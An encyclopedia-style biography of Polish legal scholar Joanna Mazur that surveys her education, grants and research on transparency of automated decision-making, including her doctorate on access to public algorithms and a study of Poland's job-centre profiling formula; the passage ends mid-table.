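# Joanna Mazur: University of Warsaw legal scholar of data and AI law

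## Education, university posts and grants

Joanna Mazur is a legal scholar at the University of Warsaw who studies European law on automated decisions, personal data, artificial intelligence and digital platforms. She is an assistant professor in the European economic law unit of the Faculty of Management. The university also lists her as an analyst at two of its research centres, the Digital Economy Lab (DELab) and the Centre for Antitrust and Regulatory Studies.

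Much of this work is about what people can find out when a public office or company lets a computer program make a decision about them, and who can step in if the program gets it wrong. Both answers depend on a few legal terms.

### Automated decisions and two kinds of European law

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of computer programs to support or replace human decisions. Mazur defines it broadly, regardless of how much a human is involved, so it includes both a program that refuses a benefit without human review and one that gives a clerk a score the clerk may ignore. Her public-sector examples are decisions on social assistance, the assignment of teachers to their next workplace and the allocation of cases to judges. None of these needs machine learning; a program applying a fixed points table would be enough. Centrum Cyfrowe (2019), a Polish think tank, similarly proposed moving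 the debate from artificial intelligence to ADM systems, which combine technical infrastructure with social procedures.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions allowed by statute. An organisation that makes such decisions must give the person meaningful information about the logic involved. Lawyers call this the right to explanation and have argued for years about how much explanation it provides.

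Article 22 is narrower than Mazur's definition of ADM. If a clerk really weighs the score before deciding, the decision probably falls outside Article 22. In December 2023, the Court of Justice (CJEU), the Luxembourg court that interprets EU law, brought Article 22 closer to her definition in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing the score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

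Each member state has at least one independent data protection authority (DPA) to enforce the GDPR. Poland's is the President of the Personal Data Protection Office. A DPA takes complaints, inspects organisations and orders changes. For the worst breaches, it can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its cases can involve anything from a shop's security camera to a bank's scoring model.

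Mazur uses "European law" for two separate systems. One is the law of the EU, which has 27 member states and makes regulations that apply in them directly. The other is the law of the Council of Europe, a larger organisation whose 46 members include the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) in Strasbourg interprets. A person can normally apply to the ECtHR only after trying the national courts. The ECtHR can find a violation and award compensation, but it cannot strike down a national law. Mazur's thesis covered both EU law and the Convention, according to her biography on the site of LSTS, a law and technology research group in Brussels. Poland belongs to both organisations, so a Polish office that runs an ADM system has obligations under both systems of law.

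### Degrees and posts

All of Mazur's degrees are from the University of Warsaw. The starting years below come from *dr Joanna Mazur*, an older staff profile from DELab UW. The specialisation and the distinction come from *Joanna Mazur*, a profile from the Murphy Institute at Tulane University in New Orleans. The two profiles agree on every graduation year.

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | Bachelor's degree in international relations |
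| 2011–2013 | Bachelor's degree, College of Liberal Arts |
| 2012–2017 | Master's degree in law |
| 2014–2016 | Master's degree in liberal arts, specialising in social sciences |
| From 2016 | Analyst at DELab |
| 2017–2020 | Doctoral study, Faculty of Law and Administration |
| 2021 | Doctorate in law, with distinction |
| From 2021 | Assistant professor, Faculty of Management |

Around 2012–13 Mazur was on three degree programmes at once, and she joined DELab a year before finishing her law degree. She therefore started her doctorate with training in social science and a job among people who study markets and work, which probably helps explain why so many of her later papers have a sociologist or an economist as co-author. According to *Joanna Mazur*, her current DELab UW profile, she "greatly appreciates cooperation with people representing other disciplines".

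Mazur wrote her doctorate in the Department of European Law. In *Prawo dostępu do informacji dotyczących zautomatyzowanego podejmowania decyzji wobec zakazu dyskryminacji*, she describes its subject as whether the algorithms behind automated decisions fall under the right of access to information or official documents. She had already presented the idea in her first year, in an April 2018 talk in Rotterdam titled "Algorithms as Public Information". The University of Warsaw's press later published the thesis as an open-access book.

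### Reports on platforms and the digital market

DELab studies how digital technology affects markets, jobs, education and public services. Two professors there, Katarzyna Śledziewska and Renata Włoch, wrote the lab's book *The Disruption of Markets, Production, Consumption, and Work*, and at least one of them co-wrote each of the DELab publications below. Mazur covered the legal side of the Digital Single Market, particularly data protection and copyright. The Digital Single Market is the EU's plan to make it as easy to trade and use services online across borders as within one country.

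Her first large work there was *Przewodnik po Jednolitym Rynku Cyfrowym* (2017), a guide to the subject written with five colleagues. In the same year she published an article with Maciej Sobolewski and Michał Paliński on whether the GDPR was a step towards a "user-centric internet". Mazur also questioned part of the EU's programme. One of its prominent measures was a regulation against unjustified geoblocking, which means turning away online customers because of the country they are in. Her 2019 article on the regulation is subtitled "A Hardly-Existing Market Facing a Hardly-Existing Challenge?"

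Mazur then wrote *Taksówkarz – cyfrowy przedsiębiorca* ("The taxi driver: a digital entrepreneur") with Śledziewska and Włoch. It appeared in 2018, when Uber's legal position was much debated in EU law. Uber presented itself as an online intermediary, which would have protected it from much national regulation. In December 2017, in a case brought by a Barcelona taxi drivers' association, the CJEU classed Uber's service as transport, so member states could apply their own transport rules to it. Mazur discussed the case in a Polish law journal with A. Szmigielski, and analysed Uber's legal situation in Poland for a research group under Marcin Serafin at the Polish Academy of Sciences. In 2023, she and Serafin published an article in *Comparative Political Studies* about how platforms contribute to delays in making and enforcing rules, and profit from them. This was an early form of her interest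 in enforcement, which now takes up much of her time.

In 2019 Mazur, Śledziewska, Kristóf Gyódi and W. Hardy wrote *Airbnb in Warsaw*, a report on the city's short-term rental market and the challenges it poses. In 2025 Mazur, Gyódi and A. Cocola-Gant published a study in the journal *Cities* on whether short-term rental regulations work, using Barcelona as the test case. Barcelona is a sensible choice because it licenses tourist flats and has spent years trying to limit their number.

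Mazur also worked on two other DELab projects, which were closer to public administration and technology policy. From October 2017 to March 2019 she was a team member in Engineroom, part of the European Commission's Next Generation Internet initiative, which looked for emerging technologies and research opportunities that the EU might support. Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time, funded the project. In 2018 she worked on a study for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development that assessed how ready the beneficiaries of its funds were to adopt e-government services.

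Some of this work reached a wider public. On 19 June 2018, the day before a European Parliament committee voted on the proposed copyright directive, the newspaper *Gazeta Prawna* published an article by Mazur whose headline translates as "The proposed copyright directive will hinder the development of creative solutions". The same year, she wrote a longer piece for a legal periodical on the directive's most disputed part, Article 13, which made platforms responsible for copyrighted material that their users upload. Her *Forbes* article of 18 April 2020 has a headline about AI "the European way" and how not to throw the baby out with the bathwater. It appeared two months after the European Commission's white paper on AI, which began the process that led to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Both headlines are warnings against clumsy regulation, but in her academic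 work Mazur more often calls for stronger safeguards. She also advised participants in a hackathon at the National Museum in Warsaw on the GDPR, the weekend after the GDPR began to apply.

### Grants and awards

Mazur's first grant of her own ran from 2019 to 2022. It came from PRELUDIUM, a scheme of Poland's National Science Centre (NCN) for researchers who do not yet have a doctorate, and funded the project "Automated decision-making and the prohibition of discrimination under European law". According to the summary the NCN published, the project starts from the premise that secrecy about how automated decision-making works endangers the EU's ban on discrimination.

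According to this reasoning, someone has to choose which variables a program treats as meaningful. The program then sorts people into categories and treats everyone in a category alike, even when their situations are not really comparable. Indirect discrimination can occur if the variables leave out what makes one group more vulnerable, because that group can then be disadvantaged even though no rule mentions it. Direct discrimination, which is worse treatment because of a protected trait such as sex or ethnic origin, becomes harder to detect because an outsider has little chance to compare individual cases.

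Mazur planned to examine how far the GDPR's right to explanation helps with this, and whether the older right of access to information could help more. For each right, she would review European legislation and case law and compare selected member states. The second half, on access to information, is essentially her doctorate.

Mazur won two personal awards soon after her degree. One was a stipend in May 2022 from START, a programme for scientists under 30 (or somewhat older, with a statutory extension). According to the Foundation for Polish Science's *START 2022 Competition Results Announced* (2022), 794 candidates competed for 100 stipends of PLN 28,000, which the winners could spend on anything. The foundation raised the stipend to PLN 36,000, then a little under €8,000, for a few winners whose work reviewers judged outstanding. The three people it named in this group were Mazur, a mathematician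 and a researcher from a biochemistry faculty. This is a strong result for a lawyer, because START covers all fields, and biology and medicine took the largest share of that year's stipends.

The second was the education minister's scholarship for outstanding young scientists, from the 2023 competition. The Ministry of Education and Science's *Stypendia Ministra Edukacji i Nauki dla wybitnych młodych naukowców* lists her among the winners in legal sciences. Polish Science's *Minister of Education and Science offers scholarships for outstanding young scientists* reports 1,828 applications. Researchers at the University of Warsaw received 24 of the scholarships, more than those at any other institution.

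Mazur's largest and most recent grant came in December 2024, when the National Science Centre (2024) awarded her PLN 971,827, roughly €225,000, for the project "New legal acts, old enforcement problems?", which started in 2025. The money is from OPUS, which is open to researchers at any career stage, so she was competing with full professors. The eleven projects above hers on the panel's list received between PLN 567,330 and PLN 1,535,506, so her grant is of ordinary size for the field. Forum Akademickie's *Ponad 660 mln zł na granty OPUS i PRELUDIUM* (2024) reports that 719 of the 4,359 applications to that round of OPUS and the parallel round of PRELUDIUM succeeded, or about one in six.

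According to DELab UW's *New legislation, old application problems*, the grant pays for a small team to compare how authorities enforce competition law, data protection law and the EU's newer digital acts. Mazur has brought some of the research to CPDP, an annual Brussels conference on privacy and data protection. CPDP's *Joana Mazur* [sic] identifies her as the project's principal investigator.

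She has also been a fellow of the Murphy Institute at Tulane, in the United States, funded by the Kosciuszko Foundation, which supports exchange between Poland and America. Neither the institute nor the foundation gives the dates of her stay. The Murphy Institute profile describes the fellowship as current and mentions the OPUS project as under way since 2025, so at least part of the stay fell in 2025 or later. It now appears to be over, because Mazur writes about it in the past tense in the Kosciuszko Foundation's *Past and Current Scholars*, where she recalls getting to know "entirely different systems of teaching and studying law".

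## Doctoral research: can an algorithm be public information?

In her doctorate, Mazur examined whether European law lets the public demand access to an algorithm that the state uses to make decisions. Hannah Bloch-Wehba had earlier studied the same question in the United States and found that courts there answered it inconsistently. Robert Grzeszczak supervised the thesis, with Magdalena Słok-Wódkowska as assistant supervisor. The reviewers were Nina Półtorak of the Jagiellonian University and Grzegorz Wierczyński of the University of Gdańsk. Mazur (2021) gives the full argument in *Algorytm jako informacja publiczna w prawie europejskim* ("The algorithm as public information in European law").

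The PRELUDIUM project compared the right to explanation and the right of access as safeguards against hidden discrimination. Mazur finds the right to explanation inadequate and gives the book's two longest chapters to the right of access. Access rights apply to public bodies, so this focus mostly excludes tools such as a bank's credit model or an employer's recruitment software. She also leaves out national law, although most requests would begin there.

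### Code in place of legal rules

The research starts from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that computer code works like law. If a drop-down menu lacks the option you need, you cannot choose it, and no judge or official has to enforce the rule. Code can also be stricter than the law it is meant to enforce. For example, software that stops people copying films and music sometimes blocks uses that copyright law allows.

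Mazur applies this to public offices. When an office automates a decision, a programmer has to turn legal provisions into instructions. If a provision has more than one reasonable reading, the programmer picks one, although programmers, unlike legislators, are not elected. Amendments to the law may also never reach the code, and some provisions are too vague to translate.

Her main example is SLPS (*System Losowego Przydziału Spraw*), the system that assigns cases to judges in Poland's ordinary courts. A ministerial regulation of December 2017 replaced a written description of how to allocate cases with a reference to an "IT tool" that uses a random number generator, without explaining in detail how the tool works. Anyone who wants to know the allocation rules therefore has to read the program. Mazur concludes that the code is in effect a legal act and that the state should publish it like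 one.

The program seems to do more than carry out the regulation's rule that cases go to judges at random. Any allocation system needs finer rules, for instance on judges with reduced duties, and if the regulation omits them, someone has put them in the software.

In other cases, such as a program that selects which districts the police patrol, there is no legal provision for the code to replace, though the code may still break the law. Mazur therefore bases her argument on the broader category of information and treats "code as a legal act" as the strongest instance.

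### What data protection law does and does not reach

Automated systems sort people into groups. Some of these groups, such as ethnic minorities or trade unions, exist in ordinary life. Others exist only in the data, and their members don't know they belong to them. Mazur expects most automated decisions to use the second kind, which makes discrimination harder to spot. For example, sorting people by home address can disadvantage an ethnic minority in a segregated city, even though the criterion looks neutral. An applicant cannot see this from their own refusal letter, so someone has to examine how the system groups everybody.

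The technology law scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale distinguish explanations of a particular decision from explanations of the whole model, which cover how its makers built it, what data they used and how well it performed in tests. Mazur wants the public to be able to study the whole model. She asks for a right of access to existing material, which is simpler than an explanation because nobody has to write anything new.

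The GDPR mostly deals with particular decisions. Mazur reads Article 22 generously, as a ban on fully automated decisions that applies even if the person affected never invokes it. She also rejects the view that an official can avoid the ban by simply approving whatever the computer proposes. But she thinks the exceptions are wide enough to allow automated decisions almost everywhere. One exception is consent, which means little if there is no realistic alternative to the service. Another is national legislation that authorises automated decisions. This exception matters most for Mazur's subject, because public offices generally act under legislation. The GDPR requires such legislation to include "suitable" safeguards but doesn't list them. Gianclaudio Malgieri's comparison of national laws found that most member states had not used this exception, while France and Hungary had added specific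 protections, such as a right to know how much weight the algorithm gives each factor.

The right to explanation had a weaker legal basis. The phrase occurs once in the GDPR, in a recital, which is part of the non-binding preamble. The European Parliament had proposed putting the right in the binding text, but the negotiators dropped it. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that people had only a right to general information about how a system works, before it decides anything. Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé disagreed, pointing out that people can use Article 15, the right of access to one's own data, at any time, even after a decision, so the answer can cover that decision. Mazur concluded that the provisions were too imprecise to help people much. In *The Right to Access Information on Automated Decision-Making*, the English abstract of the thesis, Mazur writes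 that data protection rules "do not address the systemic challenges linked to automated decision-making".

Two later CJEU judgments have made part of this criticism out of date. In SCHUFA (2023), the CJEU confirmed, as Mazur had argued, that Article 22 is a ban that people need not invoke individually. It also explained that producing a credit score can count as a decision, because otherwise the agency would not have to explain its logic to the borrower, and the bank usually would not have the information to do so. Offices and companies that let a score determine the outcome now have a much weaker defence than they seemed to have in 2021. The CJEU also tightened the exception for national legislation by requiring laws that permit automated decisions to respect the GDPR's general principles on data processing.

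In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (February 2025), the CJEU ruled on the right to explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that Article 15 entitles the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to produce the result. If the company claims that the material is a trade secret, it has to show it to the DPA or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Malgieri and Comandé were essentially right, and Mazur's complaint about imprecision is now much weaker.

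Her complaint about individual cases still stands. In the same judgment, the CJEU said that handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, would not be a good enough explanation, because the customer has to be able to understand it. The court said it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. This helps the customer, but it doesn't let a journalist or campaign group check whether the system disadvantages women or migrants. They need another legal basis for seeing the algorithm, and Mazur spends most of the book looking for one.

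### The European Convention and the judges' algorithm

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information. It does not mention seeking information, and the ECtHR was long reluctant to find a right of access in it. The court gradually changed its position and set out a test in *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016). A Hungarian NGO had asked for the names of public defenders and the number of cases each had received, to find out how well the appointment system worked. The ECtHR said that Article 10 creates no general right to state-held information, but that a right can arise if a national court has already ordered disclosure or if the applicant needs the information to exercise freedom of expression.

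In this second situation, the ECtHR looks at four conditions, all of which Mazur treats as necessary. If the applicant meets them, the state can still refuse, but it has to justify the refusal on three points. The table applies the test to a request for the SLPS algorithm, and its first four rows follow a worked example by Mazur.

| Condition | What the ECtHR looks for | A watchdog's request for SLPS |
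|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The applicant wants to contribute to public debate | Telling the public how cases reach judges, so that it can check their independence |
| Public interest | The subject matters to society | Possible manipulation of draws, or departures from their results |
| Role of the applicant | Press, NGO, researcher, blogger or similar watchdog | A group that defends judicial independence |
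| Ready and available | The state need not create new information | The source code already exists |
| Legal basis for refusing | National law provides for the restriction | The ministry would have to point to a rule |
| Legitimate aim | An aim listed in Article 10(2), such as security, confidentiality or the impartiality of judges | Security or confidentiality, most likely |
| Necessity | The refusal is necessary in a democratic society | The main battleground |

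The criteria of purpose, public interest and role should be easy to meet. Two Polish organisations, Fundacja ePaństwo and Watchdog Polska, tried to obtain the algorithm, and they are the kind of body the ECtHR has in mind.

The fourth condition is less clearly met. A ministry might say that an outside contractor holds the code. Mazur replies that it doesn't matter who holds it, because the program performs a public task. Her argument is sensible, but it is her own extension of the case law. The leading cases concerned more ordinary material, such as historical documents and a land commission's decisions, which public bodies held.

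Most real disputes would be about whether refusing access was necessary. In *ÖVG v. Austria* (2013), an association wanted the decisions of a commission that approved land sales in Tyrol. Austria had a legal basis and a legitimate aim for refusing, but it lost because it had withheld every decision and was the only source of them. In a 2006 case about a Czech power station, however, the ECtHR accepted a refusal that protected the builder's trade secrets and guarded the plant against attack. This is probably the best precedent for a government that wants to keep its software private, since vendors' secrets and the danger of tampering are the obvious excuses.

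Mazur would ask whether keeping the SLPS algorithm secret serves or damages the impartiality of the courts. The ministry would struggle to show that secrecy helps, because a properly designed lottery stays fair when everyone knows the rules, as long as nobody can predict or choose the random numbers. The ministry could publish the code and keep those numbers secret until after the draw.

Source code alone would not be enough to establish whether anyone has manipulated the draws, which is one of the things Mazur says the public might learn. It would show how the lottery is supposed to work, but not whether the court's computers ran that version or whether someone repeated a draw until a convenient judge came up. A watchdog would also need records of the draws. Similarly, the source code of a machine-learning system may reveal very little without the values the system has learned from data.

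Mazur also describes a route for individual litigants, through the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the Convention. Suppose the system kept assigning people who had protested against the government to judges whom the same government had appointed. A defendant could argue that they need to know how the system works to challenge the court's impartiality. This would be closer to the GDPR's approach because it starts from one person's case.

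The Polish courts ruled on SLPS before the ECtHR did. On 19 April 2021, two months after the date on Mazur's thesis summary, the Supreme Administrative Court accepted that the SLPS algorithm can count as public information. Mazur gives the judgment one sentence in a footnote, but it deserves more because it is support for her main claim from a senior court. The judgment rests on Polish law, so it does not show that the ECtHR would agree. Public information can also still be withheld, because Polish law has its own grounds for refusal. The ruling is roughly equivalent to passing the first four rows of the table.

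Mazur's conclusion on the Convention is suitably limited: some public-sector algorithms, in defined circumstances, fall under the right of access.

### Algorithms that EU institutions hold

A 2001 EU regulation lets people request documents from the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. It defines a document as content in any medium that concerns the institution's policies, activities or decisions.

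No court had directly decided whether a computer program can be a document, so Mazur reasons from cases about databases. In *Dufour v. European Central Bank* (2011), a doctoral student asked for the databases behind the bank's staff reports. The General Court, the lower court within the CJEU, said that content can be a document regardless of its length or how it is presented. In *Typke v. Commission* (2017), the CJEU held that whatever staff can extract from a database with its normal search tools is an existing document. If extraction would require reprogramming, the applicant is asking for a new document and has no right to it. Source code easily qualifies as a document under this approach because it is text that someone has already saved, and its complexity does not matter.

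The preamble to the 2019 Open Data Directive, which deals with the reuse of public-sector information, excludes computer programs from the definition of a document but allows member states to include them. Mazur takes the exclusion as a sign that the ordinary definition covers programs, since otherwise there would be no need to exclude them. But it could equally mean that EU legislators preferred to leave software out when they considered it.

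Even if a program is a document, the institution may refuse to release it, for instance to protect commercial interests, including intellectual property. EU institutions often respond to such problems by releasing part of a document, but Mazur warns that this could mislead people if the document is an algorithm. Readers would learn very little about who wins and who loses from a list of the criteria without their weights. She also considers a bolder argument, that code replacing legislation might deserve the especially wide access the CJEU insists on for legislative documents. She doubts that the CJEU would accept this, because it tends to define legislation by the procedure that produced it.

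### Member states and Article 11 of the Charter

National authorities make most automated decisions about people's benefits, schools or court cases, and Mazur finds that EU law currently gives no basis for demanding access to the algorithms they use. The right of access to documents in Article 42 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights covers only the EU's own bodies.

She thinks Article 11 of the Charter should fill the gap. It protects freedom of expression and corresponds to Article 10 of the Convention. Under Article 52(3) of the Charter, corresponding rights have the same meaning and scope as in the Convention, so if Article 10 now includes a limited right of access, Article 11 should too. The Charter binds member states whenever they implement EU law, so the right would apply to many of their systems.

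To see whether EU judges accepted this, Mazur searched the CJEU's case law for references to the ECtHR's decisions on access. She found four relevant cases. In two, Advocates General, who advise the CJEU, raised the point in their opinions, but the CJEU did not take it up in its judgments. In the other two, the General Court rejected it. One of these involved a journalist who had asked the European Central Bank for documents on Greece's finances. The other involved an association that wanted papers about Czech air quality, and the General Court replied that the Convention is not formally part of EU law and that the Charter must not undermine EU law's autonomy. Mazur objects that the judges borrowed from the ECtHR selectively. In the journalist's case, they noted that the law provided for the restriction but never asked whether the restriction was necessary in a democratic society.

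Her reading of the Charter is persuasive, but four cases are weak evidence of the CJEU's attitude. In the thesis summary, Mazur said only that the CJEU had not so far read Article 11 this way. In the later book, she called this a refusal. The earlier wording seems fairer, because only the lower court had expressly rejected her reading. One encouraging sign was the preamble to the Open Data Directive, which treats access to information as a fundamental right and cites Article 11.

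Mazur imagines a ministry that buys a secret system to recruit teachers. After some months, the system has put no women in senior posts and no men in the earliest years of schooling. EU law forbids sex discrimination in employment, but the people affected cannot use EU document rules to get the code from the ministry. Under her reading of Article 11, they could get it. They might already have a claim under the Convention, but EU law would give them a faster remedy, because national courts must set aside national rules that conflict with EU law.

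### Publication, precaution and expert oversight

Mazur's first preference is for judges to use existing law. New legislation takes years, and the Commission published its draft of the AI Act only as she was finishing the book. She draws a comparison with the Uber case, where judges looked past the company's description of itself, and suggests they could similarly recognise some algorithms as legal rules.

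She also wants new duties. Member states would have to publish source code when it replaces legal provisions, and public bodies would have to publish their impact assessments, whether on data protection or on human rights more broadly. The GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk processing, but organisations don't have to publish it, which Mazur thinks wastes most of its value. She would also like the EU to extend the Open Data Directive to programs that make automated decisions.

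Some of this follows environmental law, which requires states to tell the public about the effects of certain projects. Mazur had already drawn on that law in a 2019 article, "Automated Decision-Making and the Precautionary Principle in EU Law". The precautionary principle allows regulators to act against a serious risk before scientists have proved the harm. It suits secret algorithms rather well, because secrecy is often why nobody can prove harm. In the book, Mazur similarly wants states to show that their systems do not discriminate, instead of waiting for a victim to show that they do. The analogy has limits, and it supports disclosure better than bans, because an afternoon with the source code could settle some questions about a simple points table, while scientists may study a chemical for decades and remain unsure about it.

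One objection to publishing an algorithm is that it does not make the algorithm fair. Few people can read code, and a discriminatory system might keep discriminating after it is published. Some scholars would rather give access to specialist agencies or independent experts. Mazur accepts that transparency is not enough, and that the work of NGOs and journalists would not by itself make anyone accountable, but she thinks both the public and experts can have access. Poland has courts and a parliamentary research office that analyses legislation, yet nobody suggests that citizens therefore don't need access to the statutes.

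## Joint studies of public algorithms and secret source code

SLPS, the main algorithm in Mazur's doctorate, was still secret when she finished the thesis. By then, another Polish algorithm had become public. Job centres used it from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups with different rights. Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska, a sociologist at the Polish Academy of Sciences, led a research project on the system, with Mazur on the team. In *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2024) compared the algorithm with the legislation behind it and traced who had caused the differences. They presented the paper at a conference in July 2024 and published the full study in the *International Journal of Law in Context* in 2025.

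### How job centres scored the unemployed

The labour ministry began work on the system in June 2012. That year registered unemployment reached 13.4%, and more than two million people were out of work. There was little money to help them. In 2011, fewer than 13% of the registered unemployed got any active help, such as training or a subsidised job. The law gave priority to groups at particular risk, but those groups covered about 90% of the unemployed, so in practice staff chose whom to help. The ministry could not give the staff orders, because local government had run the job centres since 2000.

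Under the new system, a computer program recommended one of three "profiles of assistance".

| Profile | Help available | Restrictions and duties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Job placement | Other services only where staff could justify them |
| II | Job placement, careers advice, training, help with moving for work, subsidised jobs or self-employment, as far as money allowed | People who did not cooperate could lose all their entitlements |
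| III | Optional or outsourced programmes, which hardly existed | No regular active programmes, but no duty to look for work |

The program used a questionnaire with 24 questions. It took eight answers, including age, sex and education, from existing records. A case-worker entered the other sixteen during an interview, choosing from fixed lists. A hidden formula then gave each answer, or combination of answers, between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people who seemed harder to employ. The points counted towards either "distance from the labour market" or "readiness to enter or return to the labour market". The program added them up, applied coefficients and compared the result with fixed cut-offs, and the people it rated hardest to employ got the least help.

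Case-workers could overrule the program, but had to give reasons only if they did. They changed fewer than 4% of the profiles, although some chose their answers to get the profile they wanted. Formally, a human made every decision, so Article 22 of the GDPR might not have applied, as many lawyers read it before SCHUFA.

### Getting hold of the formula

The ministry refused to publish the algorithm, arguing that unemployed people would manipulate their answers. Its secrecy also confused the researchers Kuziemski and Misuraca, who in 2020 mistook this simple points system for artificial intelligence.

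The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish watchdog that campaigns against surveillance, took the ministry to court. In 2016 an administrative court confirmed that the formula was public information, five years before the similar ruling on SLPS. Panoptykon obtained the questionnaire, its scoring and the ministry's handbook for job centres. The ministry later relented and gave the researchers internal presentations and statistical reports. The team interviewed twelve people who had worked on the legislation or the algorithm, met the people responsible for developing it and sent the ministry written questions.

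Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur searched the 2014 statute and the minister's regulation for the basis of each question, answer and part of the formula. They then used the internal documents and interviews to work out who made each choice and when.

### Where the algorithm departed from the law

The statute provided only that the help should be appropriate to the person's needs. The regulation listed fifteen factors to consider but not how much each should count. Case-workers were supposed to weigh them individually, and courts later read the law the same way.

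One factor was the person's "reasons" for registering, but the questionnaire accepted only one, the main reason. This was a problem because registration came with free public health insurance, while only 17% of the unemployed received unemployment benefit in 2012. Someone who wanted both a job and insurance had to pick one. In the questionnaire, an interest in insurance or benefits counted as a sign of low employability, although the law entitled people to them.

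Another factor was "readiness to adapt to labour market requirements". The questionnaire covered this with a question about what people would do to improve their chances of finding work. Possible answers included moving house, working abroad and commuting for more than an hour and a half, none of which the law required. Another was working without a contract, although the Labour Code requires a written one. According to the handbook, every answer except being unwilling to do anything showed a good attitude, so a public office was giving people credit for being willing to work illegally.

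The ministry had also decided in advance what share of people should be in each profile. The target in an internal report was 20% in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III, and the team tried different versions of the formula on pilot data until the results came close. In 2015, after the legislation was finished, the ministry changed the target to 15–70–15 and adjusted the formula to match, without telling parliament or the public. This meant a person's profile could change even if their circumstances had not. The ministry estimated that the change would affect more than 10% of the unemployed, or "hundreds of thousands of people".

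The quota is the most serious discrepancy. The questions about contracts and insurance could be clumsy attempts to make vague legal terms precise, but nothing in the statute or regulation corresponds to a quota. The quota also shows that the access to algorithms Mazur argued for in her doctorate has limits. Anyone with the formula could see the points and cut-offs, but would need the ministry's internal reports to learn why the cut-offs were there.

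Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), members of the same project, had earlier checked the formula statistically in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?"). They also found that the ministry had fitted it to assumptions it had already made, and concluded that the data were unreliable and that the developers had misapplied a psychometric model, which is used to measure personal traits. So the profiles were probably a poor guide to people's needs, even apart from the legal problems.

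### The ministry's hidden choices

In 2002 the public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that automation moves power from front-line officials to "system-level bureaucrats", such as programmers and data analysts, who turn laws into code. In her doctorate, Mazur had raised a similar concern about programmers. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that in this case the ministry and the job centres had made most of the important choices.

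The algorithm seems to have shaped the legal criteria more than they shaped it, and the dates are strong evidence for this. The ministry's team had a first version of the questions and scores by 31 January 2013, six months before the ministry published its draft statute. The team tested the questionnaire in 24 job centres that summer and finished it in December. The ministry did not publish the draft regulation with the list of factors until 30 December. Parliament passed the statute in March 2014, and the regulation followed in May. One participant recalled that the law was "top secret", so the team did some things "a bit in the dark".

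The team consisted of ministry staff and representatives of eight job centres. They decided on the questions and the initial points through discussion, without statistical analysis. A statistician joined later to make the questionnaire more reliable and adjust the formula to the target proportions. The statistician had some discretion, but the team had already made the main decisions.

They also had reasons to keep those decisions out of the legislation. The formula let the ministry reduce the priority group from about 90% of the unemployed to 60%, and later 70%, without announcing a cut. It also gave the ministry influence over local offices it could not command. The job centres were short of money and staff, and their employees believed that many people registered only for the insurance. Some interviewees thought the law was too generous and saw the algorithm as a way around it, since changing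 the law was politically impossible.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur examined the written questionnaire and formula, not the source code of the program that ran in job centres. These documents would not show any further choices programmers made when they built the formula into the software. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that officials made the big decisions than that programmers made few decisions.

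### The 2018 ruling and what it left alone

In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled the provisions on profiling unconstitutional. The constitutional right to privacy requires a statute to govern the processing of personal data, but only the minister's regulation listed the types of data. The Tribunal also noted that the questionnaire changed the regulation's factors by making them more specific. It objected to this mainly because a questionnaire is not a generally binding legal act. A later government withdrew the system in 2019.

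The ruling ended profiling on fairly narrow grounds. Parliament could have answered the main objection by moving the list of data into the statute, but, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out, the discrepancies would have remained. The ministry could have kept sorting people by quota and treating a willingness to work without a contract as a good sign.

### How far one case can go

The study disproves the assumption that officials first make a law and programmers then translate it into code, but it doesn't show how often the order is reversed. The ministry developed this algorithm itself, most likely to save money, and an outside supplier might have made more of the choices. The law was also unusually open-ended, and a tax rule with fixed rates and thresholds would leave less room for hidden policy.

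In a machine-learning system, the points would come from patterns in data, so officials would not decide what each answer was worth. Someone would still have to decide how many people get help, so the finding about the quota probably applies more widely than the finding about the points. Researchers may struggle to check this, because here they needed a watchdog to win in court and a ministry that later chose to cooperate.

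### Trade agreements that keep source code secret

The ministry owned the profiling formula, but trade law can create another obstacle when a foreign company owns the software. Mazur studies this with Magdalena Słok-Wódkowska, a trade lawyer who was assistant supervisor of Mazur's doctorate. The Murphy Institute profile lists five joint articles in English from 2021 to 2024.

A growing number of regional trade agreements contain a clause on source code, the human-readable version of a program. Under it, each government promises not to demand access to code owned by a company from the other side as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The EU negotiates trade agreements for its members, so its agreements with Japan and the United Kingdom bind Poland too.

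In *Secrecy by Default* (2022), Słok-Wódkowska and Mazur argue that these clauses make secrecy the rule and leave states only "a small window" for requiring access to source code. They draw on the legal scholar Katharina Pistor's theory that assets become capital when the law gives their owners special protection. On this view, the clauses protect source code as capital and reduce states' power to regulate.

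Existing law also protects software, but less completely. Basu's *Negotiating competing interests in the Datasphere* draws on their article to explain the gaps. Copyright prevents copying of the code but does not protect the idea behind it. A patent requires an invention. Trade secrecy gives the strongest protection, but a competitor may still work out the secret independently or by reverse engineering. Unlike the trade clauses, which restrain governments, these rights mostly restrain competitors.

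The exceptions vary. Irion (2022), in *Algorithms Off-limits?*, compares several agreements, including the four below.

| Agreement | What it protects | Exceptions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
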